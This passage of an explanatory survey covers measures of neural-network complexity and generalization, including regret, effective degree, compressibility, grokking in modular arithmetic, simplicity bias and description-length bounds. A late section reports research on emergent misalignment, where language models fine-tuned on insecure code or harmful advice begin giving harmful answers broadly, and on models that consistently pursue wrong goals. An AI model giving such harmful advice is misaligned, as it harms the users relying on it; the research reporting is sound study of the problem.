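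Regret's advantage over other measures was smaller when the researchers compared only how the networks ranked. The rank correlation with the gap in loss was 0.88 for regret and 0.85 for the best activation-based measure. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found similarly strong correlations across 99 networks. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. These networks had fitted less than a quarter of their training images, so the theorem did not apply to them.

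All of these tests were in-distribution. The high correlations are also less surprising than they first appear, because each new block tests the current network on pictures it hasn't yet trained on. In these experiments, the last block contained roughly an eighth of the data, so the regret included something close to an ordinary test of a nearly finished network. Regret and the gap in loss also both subtract the final network's loss on the training data. Regret may be useful when no separate test set is available, but these correlations are weak evidence that it measures anything about the network's internal structure.

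Regret depends on a network's training history as well as on the network itself, so no one could calculate it from the finished weights alone. Two identical networks would have different regrets if one had learned its task from fewer examples.

### The degree of a curve between two inputs

The effective degree of Zhang and colleagues needs neither the weights nor the training history. Along a straight path between two data points, they fit the network's output with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, standard curves that oscillate more as their degree rises. If cₖ is the coefficient of the curve of degree k, the effective degree is

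|c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + …,

averaged over many paths. A probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path has an effective degree of 0.5. One that rises to 1 and returns to 0 in a single smooth hump has an effective degree of 1, and one with two such humps can have an effective degree of 2.

Although this measure uses only outputs, it can distinguish networks that agree on every real input. On the path from 3 + 4 to 6 + 4, the toy adder's output follows a straight line, even at inputs such as 4.5 + 4. The toy table has no detector for 4.5, so its output may drop and rise again between whole numbers. The result therefore depends on how the networks behave at inputs that may never occur in practice.

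The score also depends on the scale of the output. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5, and the networks had effective degrees of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs raised these scores to 1.34, 2.33 and 5.30, though the polynomials were no more complicated. A normalized version of the score, which divides by the sum of the coefficients' sizes, hardly changed.

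The researchers trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, each with 27 combinations of settings. They compared the effective degree with the size of the weights and with sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The effective degree had the strongest linear correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy. In versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the effective degree correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively. These tests were also in-distribution, and the researchers reported the best result among several versions of each measure. The effective degree also falls during grokking, when a network moves from memorization to a general solution.

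Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on the effective degree and tested it on five image collections that differ from ImageNet, such as sketches and photographs from unusual angles. Average accuracy on these out-of-distribution collections rose from 44.0% to 45.3% for one version of CLIP and from 53.7% to 55.3% for another. The second version also improved on ImageNet itself, from 81.4% to 82.2%, so part of its gain may reflect a generally better model. The experiment supports the penalty as a training method, but it doesn't show that someone could use the effective degree to pick, from several finished networks, the one that will do best on unfamiliar images.

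The penalty made no difference in a test where the simplest clue was unreliable. The researchers joined pictures of the digits 0 and 1 to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half gave the answer. Networks trained with and without the penalty both scored about 99.9%, and both relied on the digits. Randomizing the digits cut their accuracy to about 48%, no better than guessing, while randomizing the vehicles had no effect.

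### Compressible networks that nobody can explain

A short explanation of a network guarantees a short description of its behaviour if the explanation is complete and faithful. Suppose an explanation takes 10,000 bits and a general procedure for turning such explanations into working networks takes another 50,000. Anyone with these 60,000 bits could build a network that behaves the same way, so describing the original network's behaviour takes at most 60,000 bits.

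This guarantee applies to the best possible code, which a particular compressor may not find. Suppose a short program generates a million weights from a fixed starting number, and the network is sensitive to every one of them. The program describes the weights completely, but rounding them would damage the network, and the network's LLC could be high. A network that quantizes poorly or has a high LLC may therefore still have a short explanation.

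A network can have a short description and still be hard to understand. For example, a network could scramble a number by applying the same simple mixing rule 50 times. The rule might fit on one line, but a person who knew it would still have to work through all 50 steps to predict an output, and might find no useful pattern in them.

In practice, compressed networks are rarely short enough for that problem to arise. Storing the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at 4 bits per weight would still take 27.6 billion bits, with no labels showing what they do. If another model needed only 3 bits per weight, it would be simpler by this measure, but a researcher would know no more about its features or circuits. An LLC or an effective degree is also a single number, so researchers can't use it to tell which part to repair or whether two tasks share a part.

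## Grokking: memorization replaced by a compact algorithm

A complexity measure is easier to judge on a network whose inner workings researchers already understand. Small transformers that learn modular (wrap-around) arithmetic are the best-studied case. They often show grokking, which means they memorize their training examples quickly and only much later begin to get new ones right. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this delay in *Grokking* (2022).

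The training data came from tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with a row and a column for each number and an answer in each cell. The network trained on a random subset of the cells and was tested on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11.

When trained on half of the cells in the division table, the network reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. This run had no weight decay, the penalty on large weights. In tests on another operation, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other methods tested. The delay between memorizing and generalizing grew quickly as the training data shrank, and mostly disappeared when there was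 plenty. Long training did not always help. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized, even with 95% of the cells.

### Addition on five circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on all the rest. The finished network works as follows:

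1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies k × a/113 turns from zero.
2. Its attention and MLP layers add the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, its output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. It adds up these cosines over all the circles to get the logit of c.

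Wrapping around at 113 takes no extra step, because adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of turns. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how they separate three possible answers to 100 + 50, if all five are weighted equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
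| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first circle alone can barely tell 45 from 37, but the five together separate them easily.

Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The MLP outputs its results along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The evidence is more complete than for the similar helix in language models, where Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles.

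*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer MLPs use all the available frequencies, which would be 56 for this task, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Operations other than modular addition are harder to analyse, partly because some have no known formula of this kind, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out.

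### The algorithm forms before the jump

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues checked how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, and the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on the training data depended more and more on those frequencies, although the test loss stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The jump in test performance therefore came from the removal of the old mechanism, after the new one was in place.

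### The table and the algorithm in bits

Each answer is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, to store, so the full table of 12,769 answers needs about 87,000 bits. A network that only memorizes its training examples needs about 26,000 bits for 3,830 answers. A description of the algorithm must cover the following items. The last figure is illustrative, because it depends on the language used for the description.

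| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| The modulus, 113 | 7 |
| Which five of the 56 possible frequencies the network uses | 22 |
| The strength of each frequency, at 8 bits each | 40 |
| Which symbol stands for which number | 612 |
| The general recipe for adding angles and comparing answers | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,681 |

The algorithm takes about 2% as many bits as the full table. A description of only the answers could leave out the frequencies and their strengths, since these describe how this network adds rather than addition itself.

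The network's roughly 226,000 weights, however, take up 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each, over 80 times as many as the table the network replaces.

### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

A network that has memorized its training examples already has a training loss near zero, so it is not obvious why further training should change it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. With weight decay, training minimizes

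loss on the training examples + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the first term, but usually require larger weights, which increase the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can reduce the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other.

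A delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly than the memorizing one. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues got the usual grokking curves when the general circuit was slower but more efficient. When they made it less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits formed at the same speed, there was no delay.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is cheaper. They tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

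- **Memorizing should get more expensive as the data grows.** They trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. The weights needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples. In networks that used the general algorithm, they did not.
- **A network should be able to lose the algorithm.** They trained networks on every pair until they were perfect, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking.
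- **The strength of weight decay should not affect how much the network loses.** The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture.** At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples settled at a middling test accuracy. The theory allowed this result but did not require it.

Ungrokking is the most telling of these results. The networks lost a perfect algorithm while training on problems they already answered correctly, so the training loss alone put little pressure on them to change. The result also shows that weight decay doesn't always favour general rules, since it favours memorizing the answers when there is little training data.

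Efficiency in this sense differs from brevity, because squared weights and bits need not rank two circuits in the same order. By the bit counts above, the algorithm becomes shorter than a list of memorized answers at about 250 examples, while Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500. Even if the illustrative recipe were several times longer, it would not close that gap.

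Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is also incomplete, because some networks grok without weight decay, including the one in Power and colleagues' division experiment. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. Optimizer settings matter too. In an experiment on addition modulo 127 with 3,225 examples, *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that small learning rates led to the general solution and a larger one led to memorization. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits of varying speed and efficiency, which makes a clean switch from one to another less likely.

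### Complexity rises and then falls

If the network replaces a long table with a short algorithm, a good measure of its complexity should fall at that point. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested this on four modular operations in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by compressing the weights throughout training. They kept only the strongest directions of each weight matrix, rounded the remaining numbers and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance.

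In networks trained with their regularization method, the file size rose during memorization, peaked and then fell as test accuracy improved. Without regularization, the networks memorized, generally stayed complex and never generalized. The pattern held for several tolerances.

The rise and fall in compressed size did not appear with every compressor. Compressing the raw weights gave a nearly flat line, because the weights are mostly noise from random initialization and training. Rounding alone produced files about twice as large as the full method did, and it did not show the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay.

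Some of the fall in file size may also come directly from the regularization method. It combines weight decay and random noise with a penalty that pushes each weight matrix to rely on fewer directions, and the compressor saves space by keeping only a few directions. The experiment shows that complexity and test error fall together in these networks, but the regularization could be causing both.

DeMoss and colleagues connect complexity to generalization through a known limit on test error,

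test error ≤ training error + √(K / 2n),

leaving out some small terms, where K is the length of the compressed network in bits and n the number of training examples. With about 2,550 examples, as in their addition task, the limit is below 100% only if K is under roughly 5,000 bits. None of their networks compressed far enough for the limit to guarantee anything. Even the 1,681-bit description of the algorithm would only guarantee an error rate below about 58%, although the network makes almost no errors. The theory gives a reason to expect simpler networks to do better, but it comes nowhere near explaining how well these networks do.

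### The same circles, more or less compressible

Comparing a network with its own earlier, memorizing state doesn't show whether complexity can be used to rank finished networks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had all learned addition modulo 113, changing only the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights led to grokking, while small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already shown that it is possible to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

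The grokked and steadily trained networks had learned the same features. In both, a typical neuron responded mainly to the sine and cosine of a single frequency. Manning-Coe and colleagues then measured compressibility by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. If a is the test accuracy averaged over every share of weights removed, from none to all, the compressibility is

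c = 1 / (1 − a).

For example, a network that stays perfect until it has lost 80% of its weights and then fails completely has a = 0.8 and c = 5.

Some steadily trained networks were much more compressible than the grokked ones. Among the networks with small starting weights, training loss rose almost linearly with compressibility. Their compressibility was not related to test loss or to the local learning coefficient (LLC). The lack of a relation to the LLC surprised Manning-Coe and colleagues, because a network with more freedom in its weights should be easier to compress.

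More compressible networks did not have tidier structure either. With ten times as much weight decay, some networks kept 95% accuracy with only 5% of their weights, but their neurons no longer responded to single frequencies. In this extreme case, though, the more compressible networks had a lower test loss. During ordinary training, compressibility peaked shortly after the network generalized, then declined while the frequency structure became sharper. If the circles are the good structure, the networks that scored best on pruning had less of it.

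These results also have limits. The trade-off with training loss disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size from 64 examples to 200. Every network in the main comparison also reached 100% accuracy, so compressibility could have predicted only small differences in loss, which depend on how confident each network is in its correct answers.

Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks to classify patterns from a model of magnetism. Those networks showed no sign of developing the relevant feature before their test accuracy rose, so the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found does not occur in every case of grokking.

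### Why language models gave a different result

Urdshals and colleagues found that the LLC closely followed compressibility in the Pythia language models. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in what they compressed and what they compared.

Pruning and the LLC can disagree even in a tiny network. In the earlier example of two adders with summed outputs, the weights only have to add up to 1. The LLC is the same whether they are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. But pruning the second weight does no harm in the first case and halves every answer in the second. Weight decay favours the second case, where the squared weights sum to 0.5 instead of 1. Three plausible measures of simplicity therefore rank the two networks differently, even though both compute the same thing. In Pythia, the LLC was closely related to quantization, which rounds weights instead of removing them.

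Urdshals and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model, while Manning-Coe and colleagues compared finished networks that had all solved the same task. An LLC could distinguish memorizing solutions from general ones, as in the account of grokking in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026), without distinguishing one general solution from another. Choosing between networks that perform equally well requires distinguishing between general solutions, and the evidence from modular addition suggests that the LLC does not do this.

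### Every test problem comes from the same table

Grokking is a clear case of a general algorithm replacing a memorized table, but the generalization is within the training distribution. The test problems are the cells of the same table that were left out of training. With 30% of the cells used for training, each of the 113 symbols appears about 34 times as the first number and 34 times as the second, so the test problems contain new combinations but no new numbers. A 114th symbol would have no place on any of the circles without further training.

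Sheppard and colleagues, who made grokking faster by rewarding regular activations, take grokking as strong evidence of good representations because a network that groks has learned to solve every problem in the domain. That inference is reasonable for the domain itself, but once two networks get all 12,769 answers right, no unfamiliar inputs remain on which one could do better, so a measure of internal structure has no difference in performance to predict. A harder test would withhold a whole region of the table from training, such as every pair in which both numbers are above 56, and check whether the more compressible networks were more likely to fill it in correctly.

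## Why a simple rule can be coherent and wrong

If training leaves out a whole region of the addition table, the training data do not determine what the network does there. It might give the right sums, wrong answers that all follow one rule, or wrong answers that follow no rule. Its behaviour would be coherent in the first two cases, because one rule accounts for all the answers.

A set of answers should count as coherent only if it follows a rule much shorter than the list of those answers. Without this limit, any finite set of answers, however erratic, would count, because it follows the rule "give exactly these answers", which is as long as the answers themselves. A good check is to write down the rule and then use it to predict the network's answers to new inputs.

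Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, study networks that learn to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A network could move the main verb's auxiliary, as English does, or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different questions only when a clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main verb. The training data contain no questions of that kind, so both rules fit the data equally well. The table shows how three imaginary networks might begin questions where the rules differ.

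| Statement | Coherent and right | Coherent and wrong | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Does | Doesn't | Does |
| The dogs that do wait don't move | Don't | Do | Do |
| My walrus who does wait doesn't sing | Doesn't | Does | Don't |

Coherence differs from accuracy. The incoherent network in the table gets one question right, while the network that always moves the first auxiliary gets none. Coherence also differs from robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when the inputs change. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that tells white swans from bears by colour. It follows one rule everywhere but fails on polar bears. A bag of heuristics whose errors cancel can tolerate small changes to its inputs without following any single rule.

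Coherence also doesn't mean that a network has the intended goal. A network that forms questions by moving the first auxiliary verb can get every training example right without having learned the rule its developers intended. Even after learning the intended rule, a network can make mistakes when applying it.

### A limit on the error of short rules

The usual argument for simple rules is that a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do badly on new ones. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call this the Occam principle. It rests on the same kind of counting as the argument for short explanations, and for a rule that fits all its training examples the proof takes four steps:

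1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each rule h a description of L(h) bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all rules is then at most 1.
2. Suppose that a rule is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. The chance that it gets n independent training examples right is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. For each rule, set ε to (L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. The chance in step 2 is then below δ × 2^(−L(h)).
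4. Add up these chances over all the rules. By step 1, the total is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

error ≤ (L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 10,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the limit is (6,931 + 4.6) / 100,000, or about 6.9%. Raising the confidence to 99.99% adds only 0.005 percentage points, so the length of the rule matters far more than the confidence level. With a million examples, the limit would be 0.7%.

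*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the more general version of the limit that DeMoss and colleagues applied to grokking. This version includes a square root, which weakens the limit in this example to about 19%. Wilson notes that the code doesn't have to reflect how the network was trained, since a poor choice of code only makes the limit looser. The limit can be informative even for models with billions of weights if those weights compress well enough.

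The argument fails at step 2 when the test inputs come from a different source than the training examples, because ε in that step is the error on the training source. Suppose a rule is wrong on every statement with a clause before the main verb, and no training example contains such a clause. The rule is certain to pass all 100,000 training examples, yet it can get every test question wrong. A shorter rule would be no safer, because the argument uses the rule's length only in later steps.

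After a mild change in the inputs, a weaker limit still applies. If no kind of input is more than twice as common in the test as in training, the error can at most double, so the limit rises from 6.9% to 13.9%. If some inputs are 15 times as common, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules out any error rate. For inputs that never occur in training, there is no limit.

### Networks that use only the simplest clue

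Shah and colleagues tested which clue a network uses when any of several would be enough. Each example in one of their datasets consists of 50 numbers. One number is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers separates them equally well but needs four thresholds, because the classes alternate over five intervals. Shah and colleagues call a clue simpler if it needs fewer thresholds.

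The trained networks relied entirely on the number with one threshold. When the researchers shuffled that number between examples, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the other 49 had no effect. The networks could use those harder clues, because they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the easy one.

A network can learn an easy clue and miss harder ones that would make it more accurate. In another dataset, the easy number carried no information for 10% of the examples, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the harder numbers still allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes got only 94.0 to 94.9% of the test examples right, even with the best settings found in a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was 98.4 to 99.9%, so they must have memorized many of the training examples for which the easy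 number was uninformative, instead of learning a rule that worked for every example.

Reliance on one clue also makes a network fragile. Shah and colleagues tested this with pictures that joined digits to vehicles. They found that adding the same small change to the pictures ruined the network's classifications. More than 99% of that change was in the digits, the easier half.

These datasets are artificial, because the researchers deliberately placed an easy clue beside harder ones. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens widely in practice. Their experiments still refute the idea that a simpler rule always generalizes better, since rules based on the harder clues would have done better even on data from the original source.

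### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

More data can make a longer rule worthwhile, just as it can make a longer explanation worthwhile. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) apply this trade-off to learning in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They describe learning as a search for the shortest two-part code, and consider pictures of water birds and land birds in which water birds usually appear in front of water. The bit counts in this table are illustrative.

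| What the rule uses | Length of rule | Unexplained bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 500 | 0.30 | 800 | 6,500 | 300,500 |
| The bird's body | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 3,000 | 52,000 |
| The body and clues to where the picture comes from | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Using the background gives the shortest total description up to 6,000 examples, and using the bird's body gives the shortest from there to 160,000. Beyond that, the shortest description comes from working out where the picture comes from and using patterns specific to that place. The background is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the right answer in training but may stop doing so elsewhere. Clues to the place are also unreliable, because they won't help with pictures from somewhere new. Marty and colleagues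 use the term "robustness window" for the range between these two dataset sizes, the only range where the shortest description uses the bird alone.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. In other experiments, they added small watermarks that predicted the answer well but came in many patterns, which the network had to memorize. They estimated the length of each rule from the prequential regret of networks trained on one clue at a time.

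The theory predicted the dataset sizes at which the networks would change clues, and its predictions closely matched the observed sizes, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the digit's shape sooner when the colour was less reliable, and kept using the shape for longer when there were more watermark patterns. In the watermark experiments, simplicity therefore protected the networks from a complicated rule that would have failed on new data.

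The prediction is not fully independent of the outcome, because the rule lengths come from training similar networks. These lengths measure how quickly a network learns a clue, which is only one meaning of simplicity. The networks also moved gradually from one clue to the next, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks contain many overlapping clues that don't separate so neatly.

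The same account might explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the unreliable number. That number left one bit unexplained in 10% of cases, so a perfect rule would save 0.1 bits per example. With 10,000 examples, switching would be worthwhile only if the better rule took fewer than 1,000 extra bits. Increasing the number of examples to see whether the networks switch would test this explanation.

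### Assumptions that make the simplest rule the true one

Simplicity can also lead a network to the right answer outside its training data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on circles with four of the eight possible combinations of size, colour and background. The generator also drew the other four correctly.

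The researchers then studied a simpler version of the task. They trained a small network to return three numbers unchanged, using points near four corners of a cube, and it also returned points near the other four corners unchanged. For comparison, they trained more than 100 networks that matched it near the training corners but gave different answers near the others. These networks consistently had larger weights than the first, measured by the sum of their squares.

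This comparison favours simplicity. Each altered network had to fit different patterns in two regions, so it unsurprisingly needed larger weights. The first-auxiliary rule is a harder case because it is a single pattern that covers both familiar and unfamiliar sentences.

Ge and colleagues also prove that training with a penalty on complexity finds the right network, under these main assumptions:

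- The right answer to each input stays the same, and only the frequency of the inputs changes.
- Some setting of the network's weights gives the right answers everywhere.
- Of all the settings that fit the training source as well as possible, the right one is the simplest. The measure of simplicity must meet some technical conditions, which the sum of squared weights does.
- Every other setting that fits equally well is more complex by at least a fixed gap. Alternatively, any setting that is almost as simple must also be very close to the right one.
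- Settings where training could get stuck without reaching the best fit are clearly worse than the best fit.

With a fixed gap, the extra loss on the new inputs falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One part of the limit on this loss comes from the complexity penalty and quadruples if the gap halves. Another part grows when answers to the new inputs depend on weights that the training data hardly determine. The theorem applies to the exact minimum of the penalized loss, which SGD may not reach.

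The Occam argument depends on the assumption that the right network is the simplest. As Ge and colleagues point out, a network can give any answers outside the range of its training inputs without affecting its fit. Their theorem shows that enough data will lead to the true rule if that rule is the simplest, but it doesn't show that the true rule is the simplest. In the example of the digit and vehicle pictures, the assumption holds for the same training data if the developers want to classify the digits, but fails if they want to classify the vehicles.

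### Simpler for one word, longer for the whole sentence

Which rule is simplest can depend on how much the network has to predict. If it only has to choose the first word of a question, "move the first auxiliary" seems simpler than a rule that requires finding the main verb. But a language model has to predict every word in the sentence. Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on data that fitted both rules, comparing five training objectives on up to five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling consistently led to the rule based on sentence structure.

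To explain the result, they compared the lengths of two kinds of grammar. One builds sentences from nested phrases, so the verb agrees with its subject, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims". The other builds sentences word by word, so the verb agrees with the nearest noun, as in "my zebra by the yaks swim". They scored each grammar by multiplying its prior probability, which is higher for shorter grammars, by the probability it assigns to the training sentences. The negative logarithm of this score is the length of a two-part code.

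Their prior halves a grammar's probability for every phrase symbol and every production rule (a rule for expanding a symbol) added to it, so each counts as one bit. The last column of the table gives the total bits for each grammar they wrote by hand.

| Grammar | Sentence types | Phrase symbols | Production rules | Bits for these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases | 18 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
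| Word by word | 18 | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Nested phrases | 180 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Word by word | 180 | 41 | 63 | 104 |

The full score also covers the content of the production rules and how well they fit the sentences, but the numbers alone show why variety in the sentences matters. Nesting saves nothing when there are few types of sentence. When there are many, a grammar that can define a phrase once and use it in several places becomes much shorter than one that has to spell out every sequence, which makes the intended rule the simpler one.

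The transformers tended to follow the nested structure when the nested grammar had the higher score, and failed to follow it in a case where the word-by-word grammar scored higher. The evidence covers only a few artificial datasets and small transformers. A shorter grammar could also exist outside the handwritten set, so the researchers searched for improvements to their grammars and repeated the comparison.

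### Harmful behaviour that spreads

A rule can also become shorter by losing a condition. In emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour spreads beyond the narrow examples that a model trained on. For instance, a language model trained further on insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as having argued that this broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

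One possible reason is description length. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". If every example in the extra training concerns medicine, the condition makes the rule longer without improving its fit. But this is a conjecture, because behaviour that is easy to induce may not have a short description inside the model.

The results of Li and colleagues count against a single unconditional rule. They gave six language models extra training on harmful examples and tested them on 822 questions. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations for the harmful examples. Questions further from that average tended to get less harmful answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the original models' answers,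 the correlation was only −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and from the layer with the strongest correlation. Many other layers showed the same trend, however. For three of the four sets of harmful examples (all but the insecure code), the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for harmful answers.

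When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training examples, such as from advice to code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also looked for a direction in the activations for misalignment in general. In one model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical and insecure-code training were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model with medical training made it more harmful.

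*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also casts doubt on how stable the behaviour is. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Response length was apparently a spurious feature of the training data, much like the background in the bird pictures. Broad misalignment may still be easier to learn than narrow misalignment, but the evidence doesn't show that models learn one stable rule to cause harm.

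### Consistent errors and random ones

Some errors follow no rule at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting at random. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error.

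Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. The first gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked any one of a fifth of the questions, and is always right on the rest. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has an 80% chance of being right on each question and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. With squared error, its bias² is 0.053 and its variance is 0.347, so its error-incoherence is 0.87.

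This measure compares repeated answers to the same input, while coherence in this section concerns answers to different inputs. A network that gave each unfamiliar sum an arbitrary answer, and repeated that answer every time, would have an error-incoherence of 0 even though no short rule would describe its answers. A low value can therefore reflect either a consistent wrong rule or a set of unrelated fixed mistakes.

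Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but even on the same question, longer attempts had more random errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run.

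Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

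Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of capable models on hard tasks will more often resemble accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they believe the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified for those tasks. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model towards a poorly specified goal. Training data that fit two rules can create the same problem, since a more capable network may apply the wrong rule more reliably.

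The distinction also affects which remedies work. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Asking the same network again can therefore correct random slips, but not a consistent error such as always moving the first auxiliary.

### What simplicity needs to favour the intended rule

A preference for simplicity favours the intended rule only if that rule has the shortest total description, including the bits needed to list its exceptions. Developers can make this happen by adding examples on which the rival rules give different answers. Suppose a wrong rule is 1,500 bits shorter than the intended one, and there are 100,000 yes-or-no examples. Identifying 140 exceptions among them takes about 1,500 bits, so an ideal learner would switch to the intended rule once the wrong one failed on about 140 examples,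 or 0.14%.

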